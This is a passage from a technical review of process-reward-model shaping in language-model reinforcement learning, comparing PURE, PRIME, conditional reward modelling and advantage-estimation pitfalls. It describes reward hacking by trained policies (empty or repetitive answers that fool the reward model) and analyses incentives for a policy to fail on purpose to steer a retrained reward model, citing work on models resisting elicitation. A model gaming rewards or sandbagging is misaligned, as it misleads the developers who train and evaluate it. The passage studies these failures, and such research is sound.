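The rewards for an answer of T steps therefore add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the learned probability that the answer is right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues regard this link to the outcome as the method's main advantage. But the theorem requires a terminal potential that does not depend on the answer, and log S(T) depends on it. If the final scores in the two-branch example are values of S(T), the expected returns with a verifier are −0.07 for A and 0.37 for B. The preference for B is stronger than before because low scores have large negative logarithms.

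A perfect policy would be safer. Since log S(T) is never positive, no wrong answer can have a return above 0. A right answer has a positive return if the PRM gives it a probability above 1/e (about 0.37), so if a prompt has at least one such answer, the answer with the highest return is right.

They also train policies without any verifier. The original reward is then zero for every answer, so every policy is already optimal and the theorem's guarantee is trivial. Shaping with a terminal potential of zero would give every answer to a prompt the same return. These policies therefore learn only from log S(T), the term that a zero terminal potential would remove.

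The policy trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these rewards alone averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on an ordinary PRM and 43.7% for one trained on the verifier alone. Training on both the new rewards and the verifier gave 49.7%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so small differences mean little.

During training with the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the answers became long and repetitive. This did not happen with conditional reward modelling. Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to the link between steps and outcome. A simpler possible reason is that log(1 − h(t)) is never positive, so repeating a step cannot raise the total.

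### Sums and minimums in PURE

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summation itself causes reward hacking with PRMs. Its PRM learned from PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions, and gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones. One answer from training had three steps of thinking about the problem and six of solving it. Four of the solution steps had negative scores, yet all nine scores summed to 2.54. Training on the sum therefore made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, and the policy learned to think about problems without solving them.

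Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one has the worst step's score as its return, and every later step has a return of zero. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T),

with a temperature T of 0.1, and sum the results as usual. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4, almost all the weight falls on −0.4, so the sum is about −0.4. In the nine-step example, the minimum-based return made every step less likely, above all the first incorrect one.

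Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Some runs used only the PRM, some used only a verifier, and others used the PRM on all problems and the verifier on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks. Every model trained with the PRM used the minimum-based return.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Verifier only | PRM and 10% verifier |
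|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, whether the PRM was used alone or with verifier rewards. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When the minimum score was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many steps as the verifier-only run to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark.

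Almost all of the combined run's lead over the other two, at an average of 53.3%, comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which it scored 82.5% and the others 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the combined run averages 46.0% and the others 45.4% and 45.3%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate scores when results are noisy. Still, the combination had the highest average with all three models.

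They describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- **Thinking without solving.** This is the failure in the nine-step example. It occurs when some kinds of step earn much higher scores than others and summation widens the gap.
- **Answers with a single, very long step.** These appeared when the researchers subtracted an average step score from the reward of every step. Suppose the average is 0.1 and two answers both have a minimum of 0.6. An answer with one step then has a total of 0.5, while one with ten steps has −0.4. The policy learned to put everything into one step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline that does not penalise the number of steps.
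- **Answers with no reasoning at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and judges each step without knowing whether anything will follow, so it scored these harmless openings highly.

The minimum did not prevent the empty answers. Every run that used only the PRM eventually showed reward hacking, which began around step 270 in the run reported in detail. The PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. A minimum may even encourage empty answers, since an answer with no difficult steps has no low scores. Adding the verifier for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

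Training can still collapse with a verifier, as it did at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a combined run. Only a few steps earlier, the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive answers that the verifier accepted, and it quickly learned to repeat itself. Giving such answers no reward hardly helped, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed.

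### Whether summation is to blame

The experiment compared summing raw scores with taking their minimum. It did not test summing the differences between successive scores, so it cannot show that summation itself is at fault. In the nine-step example, the fourth step scored 0.90 and the fifth −0.53. If these scores were potentials, the shaping reward for the fifth step would be −0.53 − 0.90 = −1.43, and the shaping rewards for the whole answer would sum to the negative of the prompt's score. Further thinking steps could not change that total.

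Other systems sum their process rewards without collapsing. PRIME's token rewards add up to one learned score for the answer, and those of conditional reward modelling add up to a logarithm that is never positive. These systems suggest that summing alone did not cause the collapse in PURE's failed runs, although the comparison is imperfect because their PRMs differ from PURE's and PRIME also retrains its PRM. More likely, the runs failed because the scores did not cancel, so the total grew with every step the PRM scored positively. Summing also makes the rewards larger, and larger updates can destabilise training by themselves. Averaging the scores over the steps would have separated this effect from the others.

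Using the minimum score stops the total from growing but does not restore invariance. If the remaining steps of every answer in the two-branch example score at least 0.9, the lowest score is 0.3 through A and 0.9 through B. Adding the outcome reward gives 1.1 for A and 1.3 for B, so B is still wrongly preferred, as it was with raw scores.

Potential-based shaping could not simply have replaced the minimum in PURE, because 90% of the problems in the combined runs and all of those in the PRM-only runs had no outcome reward. On those problems, shaping with a terminal potential of zero would have taught the policy nothing. PURE uses its PRM as a substitute for the verifier, whereas shaping assumes a verifier is available. A fair test of the diagnosis would use only problems with verified answers and compare three uses of the same PRM: summed scores, the minimum score, and differences of a potential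 that ends at zero.

The table classifies the schemes for γ = 1, with process rewards at full weight and before any adjustment for baselines.

| Scheme | Sum of process rewards over an answer | Terminal term | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, with finished answers set to zero | Minus the prompt's potential | Zero | Yes |
| Exact progress under a prover, summed | Outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the prompt | True outcome | Yes, since it only rescales the outcome reward |
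| Progress credited to the immediate step | Not used | None | No, unless the prover is the policy itself |
| Implicit PRM, as in PRIME | r(y) | Learned score of the answer | No, but a perfect policy stays correct if no wrong answer outscores the best-scored right one by 1 or more |
| Prefix values, differences summed | Learned value of the finished answer | The same value, unless the program sets it to zero | Only if set to zero |
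| Conditional reward modelling with a verifier | log S(T) | Learned log-probability of a right answer | No, but a perfect policy stays correct if some right answer has S(T) above 0.37 |
| Conditional reward modelling without a verifier | log S(T) | The same | There is no outcome reward to preserve |
| Raw step scores, summed | Total of all scores, which can grow with every step | None that cancels them | No |
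| PURE's minimum | About the lowest step score | Lowest step score | No, though extra steps cannot raise the total |

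## Second dispute: whether a policy can gain by influencing the next version of the potential

When finished answers have a potential of zero, shaping changes an answer's return only by the prompt's potential, which is the PRM's score for the prompt. The policy can't affect that score within one update round, because it is fixed before the policy writes anything. But if the developer retrains the PRM on the policy's answers, frequent failures in this round will lower the same prompt's score in the next.

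The policy can influence any PRM retrained in this way. Whether it learns to exploit this influence depends on whether the training method rewards an answer for its effect on later versions of the PRM.

### What an ordinary update rewards

In round k, a policy-gradient program estimates how a small change in the policy's parameters would change

Jₖ = expected outcome − Φₖ(prompt),

with the PRM's parameters held constant. An answer's reward-to-go stops at its last token. If the answer changes the next PRM, the effect appears only in the rewards of later answers, and the program does not add those to this one. The prompt's score therefore remains only a baseline, whatever the answer does to the PRM afterwards.

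A learner that ignores the later effects of its behaviour in this way is called myopic. Using a critic that predicts rewards only up to the end of the answer doesn't change this. But if a program failed to mark the end of an answer as the end of a run, the critic's predictions could extend into later answers and pass credit back from later rounds to earlier ones.

### When failing on purpose pays

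Suppose a learner maximises the sum of its shaped returns over three rounds and can succeed on a prompt at any rate up to 0.8. After round 1, the developer fits the PRM to that round's success rate and uses the fitted PRM in rounds 2 and 3. Φ₁ is the prompt's potential in round 1.

| | Succeed at 0.8 throughout | Fail on purpose in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.8 − Φ₁ | 0 − Φ₁ |
| Round 2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
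| Round 3 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| Total shaped return | 0.8 − Φ₁ | 1.6 − Φ₁ |
| Total outcome reward | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Failing on purpose in round 1 doubles the shaped return before Φ₁ is subtracted, even though it loses a third of the real successes. If s is the success rate in round 1, the total is s − Φ₁ + 2(0.8 − s) = 1.6 − s − Φ₁. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 in round 1 but subtracts 0.1 in each of the two later rounds. An ordinary policy gradient includes only the round 1 gain, so it raises s, while a learner that optimises the whole sum lowers it.

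The size of the gain depends on how the developer retrains the PRM. If each new version matches the success rate of the round just before it, the success rates from rounds 1 and 2 cancel, and the total is the success rate in round 3 minus Φ₁. Failing in round 1 then doesn't change the total. If the PRM learns equally from all earlier rounds, its score in round 3 is the average of the first two success rates, and failing in round 1 raises the total from 0.8 − Φ₁ to 1.2 − Φ₁. The longer old failures affect the PRM's scores, the more reason the learner has to fail early.

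To gain from influencing the next potential, the learner must also fail first and succeed later, but a prompt normally contains nothing that identifies the training round. A policy with the same success rate s in every round has a total of s − Φ₁, so it does best by succeeding as often as it can.

### Carrying the potential from one answer to the next

The three-round total is wrong because the program subtracts the prompt's potential at the start of every answer without first adding it. We can fix this by treating all of training as one long run, in which each finished answer leads to the next prompt. A finished answer has potential 0, so this step adds Φ(next prompt) − 0, with Φ computed by the new PRM.

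If the learner succeeds at 0.8 throughout, it now earns 0.8 on entering round 2 and another 0.8 on entering round 3, so its total is 2.4 − Φ₁. If it fails in round 1, both extra rewards are zero and its total stays at 1.6 − Φ₁. The two totals differ by 0.8, which is the real difference in successes.

These extra rewards should count only in the total over all rounds. If a developer using an ordinary policy gradient added them to the return of the preceding answer, that answer would earn reward for raising the next PRM's scores, while the matching subtraction would be applied to a later answer. The repair would then create a new incentive to influence the PRM. With γ = 1, it is simpler to use shaped rewards within each round and compare results across rounds by outcome reward alone.

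### Potentials over a learner's whole history

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) give the general form of this repair in *BAMDP Shaping*. They work with Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes (BAMDPs), in which the agent does not know at the start which task it faces. A state consists of the agent's current situation and its full history of states, actions and rewards. A policy is therefore a complete learning algorithm, because it chooses actions based on that history. The best algorithm has the highest expected return, averaged over the tasks it might face and including the reward it receives while still learning.

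In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where it can eat for a reward of 21. In one case out of ten, a nearby bush offers better food, but going there to find out carries a penalty of 5. The value of looking depends on what the caterpillar could do with the information, so the best algorithm has to plan its own learning. Similarly, a learner that fails on purpose in round 1 is planning what the PRM will learn.

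Lidayan and colleagues give each history h a potential φ(h). The shaping reward at time t is

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ₋₁ is the same history without its latest step. The terms cancel over the learner's whole life, not just within one episode. What remains is −φ(h₀), the potential before the algorithm has acted, so shaping lowers the expected return of every algorithm by the same amount. The best algorithm for the shaped problem is therefore the best for the original one. They also prove the converse, that no other form of shaping guarantees this in every such process.

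The scores of a retrained PRM fit this definition if the PRM learns only from past answers, because the history then determines its parameters and therefore its score for the current text. So a potential that learns from the policy can have an exact guarantee, provided that the shaping rewards continue across the boundaries between answers.

The theorem assumes a discounted run that never ends. If the learner maximises its return over k steps, a term γᵏφ remains, and Lidayan and colleagues show that it can reduce that return by at most 2γᵏ times the largest potential over those steps. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, this bound does not shrink as k grows. The developer then has to set the potential to a fixed value at the end of training, as Grześ required at the end of an episode.

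They tested the exact result on meta-learning, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm over many tasks. The inner agent had ten pulls on two slot-machine arms, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other 0.9, without knowing which was which. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever arm had paid out first. Shaping with this potential helped the outer program find good strategies sooner, and the program still converged to an optimal one. When they used the count directly as a reward instead, the agents kept pulling the first arm to pay out, even when it was the worse arm.

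For an agent that learns a single task in separate episodes, the guarantee is only approximate, and the potential must be bounded and never fall during training. Over an episode of N steps starting at time t, the shaping rewards add up to

γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ), where n = N.

The first term depends on what the policy does. But a potential that meets the condition must level off. For any margin ε, there is a point after which the potential can rise by less than ε, so no policy can gain more than ε by raising it. The theorem does not specify when this point comes, and it could be after training has stopped. The proof also assumes episodes of equal length. If an episode ends early, the program has to add the remaining shaping rewards at the last step.

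An experiment with Mountain Car shows why a potential that never falls can be useful. In this standard task, a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Agents rewarded for their distance from the bottom learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential neither misled nor helped them, possibly because the agent loses on the way down what it gained on the way up. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential helped agents reach the goal sooner.

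A retrained PRM does not meet this condition, but Lidayan and colleagues note that a developer may replace a potential between batches if it stays fixed within each episode. A PRM that changes only between update rounds does stay fixed within each episode. However, their point applies to the best policy within an episode, so a policy can still gain by failing on purpose over three rounds.

### Reward learning that an agent can steer

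In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a more general version of the problem. Their agent learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it, so it may act to change what it learns. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the right reward function, so the agent can only discover it.

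They illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The banker's reward function returns 10 and the doctor's returns 1.

- If the parents are known to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either one reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.
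- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child expects the same average result from both. The process is not riggable, but it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent matters whenever they disagree.

An agent in a riggable process may choose an action that is sure to lose reward. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet if either reward function were held fixed, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

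In a small grid world, they also found agents that avoided learning. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent asked neither, stayed officially undecided and collected the banker's money. Its apparent return was 4.9, and its true return was −0.1.

These terms apply to PRMs if we treat the shaped reward of later rounds as the reward function being learned. A PRM retrained on the policy's own success rate is then riggable. In the three-round example, the prompt's next score is 0.8 if the policy tries and 0 if it fails on purpose. The agent in the theory knows how its actions affect what it learns and plans accordingly, whereas a myopic policy gradient would gain nothing from that influence. The policy can therefore steer a riggable PRM, but training won't necessarily lead it to do so.

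A frozen PRM is uninfluenceable because nothing the policy writes changes its scores. Setlur and colleagues' use of a separate prover suggests a less restrictive option, which is to retrain the PRM but keep the prover fixed. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time after step A, that rate depends only on the prover and the problem, and the policy can only affect how soon the PRM learns it. In practice, a neural network generalises from its training texts, so a policy could still shift the scores of some texts by writing others.

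As a general fix, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some default policy. For a PRM, the developer could retrain on answers from a fixed reference model. If that model succeeds half the time, the prompt's score in rounds 2 and 3 is 0.5 whatever the policy does. Succeeding throughout then earns 1.4 − Φ₁, and failing in round 1 earns 0.6 − Φ₁. But the PRM would no longer learn from the policy's new answers, and learning from them was the main reason for retraining it.

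Steering matters more when a PRM replaces the verifier. Bahrpeyma classifies training from human feedback with a retrained reward model as reward replacement, not shaping, and points out that invariance is then undefined unless an explicit construction links the new reward to the original task. A learner that optimised across rounds could then change the objective its later answers must meet.

### Tests for hidden incentives

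In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used deliberately simple tests to investigate whether real algorithms respond to such opportunities. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to exploit it given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. A retrained PRM can create an incentive to fail on purpose that stays hidden from an ordinary policy gradient.

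One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 now and adds 1 to its next reward. The discount factor is zero, so only the current reward counts and the agent is supposed to defect. Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always defected. Adding an outer loop that adjusted the learning process often produced cooperation. One such loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Another was a second REINFORCE learner that optimised the total reward over several steps.

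An incentive can affect behaviour even when the learner does not look ahead. Myopic Q-learning, with no outer loop, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. The reward is higher just after the agent has cooperated. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate again at that point, so its estimates credit the current move with the benefit of the previous one. Population-based training also produced cooperation when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that selection favours learners whose past behaviour has put them in a good position.

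The parallel with deliberate failure is only partial, because failing on purpose helps a policy only if it stops failing later. A constant policy can benefit from cooperating, since an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per move, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. The equivalent for PRMs would be to train several policies in parallel and give each one a PRM retrained on another's answers. Swapping worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate and also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster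 than ordinary training did.

### Language models that optimise across rounds

A developer can introduce this kind of selection by comparing training runs. Suppose each run has its own PRM, fitted after round 1, and the developer keeps the run with the highest average shaped reward in rounds 2 and 3. A run that failed in round 1 and then recovered scores 0.8. A run with a success rate of 0.8 throughout scores 0, so the developer discards it, although both runs now succeed equally often. The round 1 failure could have been bad luck rather than planning by the policy. The same problem can arise when an automated search chooses learning rates or checkpoints by shaped reward. Comparing runs by verified success rate avoids the problem.

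A language model can also optimise over several attempts within one context if its training reward is the sum over all of them. The context shows which attempt the model is on, so it could learn to fail first and succeed later. Even a frozen PRM can create this incentive, because its score at the start of a new attempt may depend on the earlier attempts in the text. Suppose failing on purpose loses an expected 0.8 on the first attempt and lowers the starting score of each of three later attempts by 0.3. If the potential returns to zero after every attempt, the lower starting scores gain the model 0.9, more than the 0.8 it lost, provided that its real chance of success on those attempts has not changed. Treating the whole context as one run, with a potential of zero only at its end, removes the incentive.

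Wu and colleagues give a general condition that would apply here. Process rewards lead only to behaviour that is best for the outcome if, after every possible history, each action that maximises the total process reward also maximises the expected outcome. Failing on purpose violates this condition at the first attempt. In their experiments, agents with fixed weights identify a hidden target by calling noisy tools and learning from the evidence in their context. Each context covers a single episode, so the experiments don't test whether a model would sacrifice one attempt to gain on others.

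More recent work on language models shows that a model's behaviour during training can affect the result of that training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to underperform in particular ways could resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their abilities. Because the researchers built in that behaviour deliberately, the result does not show that ordinary training would reward it. A direct test would give a model several attempts per context, with a PRM that responds to earlier attempts. It would compare first-attempt success when the potential returns to zero after each attempt with first-attempt success when the potential carries over to the next.

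## Third dispute: whether the guarantee survives the way advantages are computed

Even when shaping leaves a task's optimal policies unchanged, the training program can use the rewards in a way that favours worse answers. Bahrpeyma points out that the 2012 theorem is about the shaped task, not about any learning algorithm. The proof adds up all the rewards of a run, but training programs compute advantages from those rewards, and several common methods weight a potential differently when the policy arrives at a text than when it leaves.

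Plain REINFORCE avoids this problem because the potential remains only as a harmless baseline. Other methods can leave an extra term that depends on the chosen token. These terms follow algebraically from the algorithms' definitions, but the numbers illustrating them are invented.

### A critic that lags behind the PRM

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). If V is the critic's estimate of future reward, GAE first computes an error for each step,

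δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and then adds up the errors from that step onwards:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage relies on the critic's estimate for the next state. At 1, it relies on the rewards that actually followed, which removes the bias of a poor critic but adds noise.

The correct shaped value of a text is V₀(s) − Φ(s), where V₀ is the policy's expected outcome reward. If retraining raises the PRM's score by Δ(s), the correct value falls by Δ(s), so a critic that has not caught up is too high by that amount. This changes each δₜ by γΔ(sₜ₊₁) − Δ(sₜ), and the advantage by

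−Δ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Δ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΔ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Δ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

The first term is a baseline. The rest depends on which texts the chosen token leads to, and it disappears only at λ = 1.

Suppose γ = 1, λ = 0.95, and retraining has raised the scores of the next ten texts by 0.2 each. The false advantage is 0.05 × 0.2 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹), or about 0.08. It grows with the length of the answer. If the score of every unfinished text rose by 0.2, the false advantage would be 0.045 for a token followed by five more such texts and 0.185 for a token followed by fifty. The program would then favour long answers, even though the scores of all unfinished texts had risen by the same amount.

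The lag can also reverse a ranking. In the two-branch example, suppose the old PRM scored A at 1.0 and B at 0.15, and retraining corrects these scores to 0.8 and 0.4. The critic's error now favours B, because B's score rose and A's fell. If all unfinished texts in a branch share its score, B gains 0.45 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) on A, where n is the number of such texts. From n = 43, this exceeds A's real lead of 0.4, so the update favours B, the worse step, even though both PRMs correctly ranked A higher.

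After a single retraining, the error fades as the critic learns. If the PRM changes every round, some error remains. For example, if scores rise by 0.02 per round and the critic halves its error each round, its estimates at the start of each round eventually settle at about 0.04 too high.

The PPO runs by Cui and colleagues used γ = λ = 1, so a lagging critic could not have biased them in this way. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also notes that GAE at these settings reduces to the reward-to-go minus the critic's value when the program adds no estimated value after the last step.

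A program can keep a smaller λ if it corrects the critic. One way is to train the critic on outcome rewards alone and subtract the current PRM's score from its output. The error for each step is then

rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γ[V₀(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V₀(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)] = rₜ + γV₀(sₜ₊₁) − V₀(sₜ).

With a critic corrected in this way, the PRM cancels out of the advantages for any value of λ, so shaping is safe but has no effect on them. If the critic always outputs zero, GAE gives the same advantages as using the PRM as the critic without shaping. So any benefit of shaping under GAE must come from the PRM correcting for the critic's errors.

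### Subtracting an average from every step

Group-based methods have no critic, but subtracting an average can bias their updates. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses a form of GRPO that pools the rewards of all turns in a group of conversations, subtracts their mean from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. PRIME also subtracts an average from each token's reward before summing the rewards.

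If the average is μ and n steps remain, the shaping part of a step's weight becomes −Φ(sₜ) − nμ. The policy influences n, because it decides when to stop writing. Subtracting the average from every step therefore has the same effect as adding a reward of −μ to each step.

With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards for an answer sum to minus the prompt's potential. If that potential is 0.5 and answers average five steps, the mean shaping reward is −0.1 per step. Subtracting this mean adds 0.1 to every step, so ten extra steps add 1.0, as much as a correct answer does. Scaling can make this worse. If the step rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the program standardises outcomes separately, ten extra steps add 5. If half the answers are correct, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a correct answer scores only 2 more than a wrong one.

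As long as the prompt's score is positive, the mean reward is negative, so subtracting it favors longer answers. PRIME's token rewards can have a positive mean, in which case longer answers lose. If the average answer has 1,000 tokens and a total process reward of 0.5, every token loses 0.0005, and 500 extra tokens subtract another 0.25. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in training: when they subtracted a positive average, their policy learned to put its whole answer into one step.

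*SocialRL* proves that GRPO's update approaches the direction of the true policy gradient as the group grows. This is consistent with the length effect because the proof assumes that every conversation has the same number of turns, so n depends only on the position in the conversation and nμ is a harmless baseline. The result does not carry over to answers whose length the policy chooses. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) extends its own theorem to GRPO with process rewards, but it assumes that the computed advantage is accurate, which is the point in dispute.

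The remedy is to add up the rewards before subtracting the average. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* does this by centring the returns from each step onwards. Under potential-based shaping, the shaping return from a step is −Φ(sₜ), and neither this return nor its group average depends on the next token. But the paper's process returns are meant to distinguish runs with identical outcomes, which potential differences that end at zero cannot do on average.

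### Giving each step only its own reward

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) multiplies each action's score by a score for the group of actions it belongs to. It then standardises these products over all steps in the sampled runs and uses them to adjust the outcome advantage. The products are not potential differences, so the shaping theorems would not cover them even without the standardisation.

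If a program standardises potential differences and credits each one only to the step that produced it, subtracting the mean no longer favours long answers. It lowers each step's weight by the same constant, and later steps do not add to that reduction. But, as with other one-step credit, no later term cancels the gain from reaching a promising text. Before standardisation, the inaccurate PRM in the two-branch example moves the comparison by 0.6 towards B and the retrained PRM moves it by 0.4 towards A, so the ranking depends on the PRM's accuracy.

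### A PRM fitted to the answers it scores

The earlier example of a PRM that memorises its batch is an extreme case of a more general effect. Write o for the outcome and Φ₋(s) for the score that the PRM would have given if this answer had not been in its training data. If fitting moves the score a fraction h of the way towards o, the token's weight is

o − [(1 − h)Φ₋(s) + ho] = (1 − h)(o − Φ₋(s)).

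The update shrinks by the factor 1 − h. In the extreme case, h is 1/n for a text that n answers share.

Group averages have a milder form of the same flaw. If the program subtracts the mean outcome of a group of four answers from each one, each answer loses a quarter of its own outcome, so the expected update is three quarters of its proper size. *SocialRL* also finds a correction proportional to one over the group size. A larger learning rate can offset this reduction because it is the same for every token, but it can't offset the error from a fitted PRM, where h varies from text to text. Leaving each answer out of its own average solves the problem for groups. For PRMs, the program can either score before fitting or fit on one half of the prompts and score the other.

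In PRIME, the leak from fitting first strengthens the outcome signal instead of weakening it, because the PRM's score for the finished answer counts as reward. Fitting raises that score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. If each moves by 0.1, a right answer's lead over a wrong one grows by 0.2. This fits the finding by Cui and colleagues that scoring again after the PRM update made little difference to the policy's rewards, though their experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

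### Clipping and mismatched discounts

PPO limits how far an update moves the policy by using the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Typically, PPO ignores a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1.2 and a negative advantage once it falls below 0.8. A baseline can change the advantage's sign, and therefore whether PPO ignores it.

Suppose the policy chose A and B equally often when it generated the batch, and earlier updates on that batch have since raised A's probability to 0.625. The ratios are 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Without clipping, the average update to the log-odds of A would be +0.094, with or without shaping. With clipping, it is −0.094 without shaping. With both clipping and shaping, it depends on the prompt's score and is −0.070 for a score of 0.5 and −0.066 for a score of 0.6.

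Any baseline, including an ordinary critic, has this effect, so it is not an objection to shaping in particular. The effect also cannot occur on the first update from a batch, when all the ratios are 1.

Discounts cause a more persistent error if the shaping rewards and the return use different ones. Suppose the program computes each shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without a discount, but discounts later rewards by γ when it adds them up. The total is

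−Φ(sₜ) + (1 − γ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γΦ(sₜ₊₂) + γ²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

Using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a discounted return can favour longer answers. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5 for every partial answer, an answer that passes through ten more partial answers gains 0.048, and one that passes through a hundred more gains 0.317. The opposite mistake is to use γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in an undiscounted return, which subtracts (1 − γ) times the sum of the later potentials. A hundred partial answers at 0.5 then reduce the return by 0.5, so training favours short answers and partial answers with low potentials.

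Zhao and colleagues introduced the first mismatch on purpose, to let the potentials influence the policy. PRIME's formula discounts the token rewards but not the outcome reward, but this difference has no effect when γ = 1.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Experiments on simpler learners show that a lot can depend on details that are irrelevant to the theorem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward of every step except the last, where a compensating amount keeps the optimal policy the same.

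In the first experiment, a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid received the ideal potential, the optimal value function. Whether this helped depended on the agent's starting Q-values. If they were all 1 or all −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but left the agent unstable for a while, and starting at 0.01 fixed that. If the starting values are too high, each action's estimated value drops once the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all. If they are too low, the agent may settle on whichever poor action it tried first.

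To remedy this, the researchers choose b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where Q_init is the starting Q-value and r is the usual reward per step. In a second grid experiment, with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, this formula gave a b of 0.05, 0 or −0.05, depending on the starting Q-values. Only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. A b of 0.05 lowers the potential by only 1.

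When each step instead gave a reward of −1, the matching b was close to 1, which lowered the potential by about 20. Every ending, including a timeout, then gave a reward of about 20. Some runs learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had timed out.

The experiments also covered DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shaping helped when b was zero or negative, but performance was close to zero with any positive b. In Mountain Car, where each step costs 1, the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 worked best.

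For a language model with γ = 1, adding a constant to the score of every unfinished text does not change REINFORCE's expected update. It does if the program subtracts an average from every step. Raising the prompt's potential from 0.5 to 1.0 doubles the bonus for each extra step, from 0.1 to 0.2. Müller and Kudenko also warn that a potential that changes during training can leave the learned Q-values too high or too low for the agent to use the new guidance well. They leave this problem, the tabular counterpart of a lagging critic, to future work.

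### A potential taken from the learner itself

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the learner's current value estimate as the potential. The potential is ηV(s), where η is a constant and V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s. It changes with every update of the learner, so the learner trains on rewards that depend on its own estimates.

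For a table of Q-values, each update becomes

Q(s, a) ← r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)E[V(s′)].

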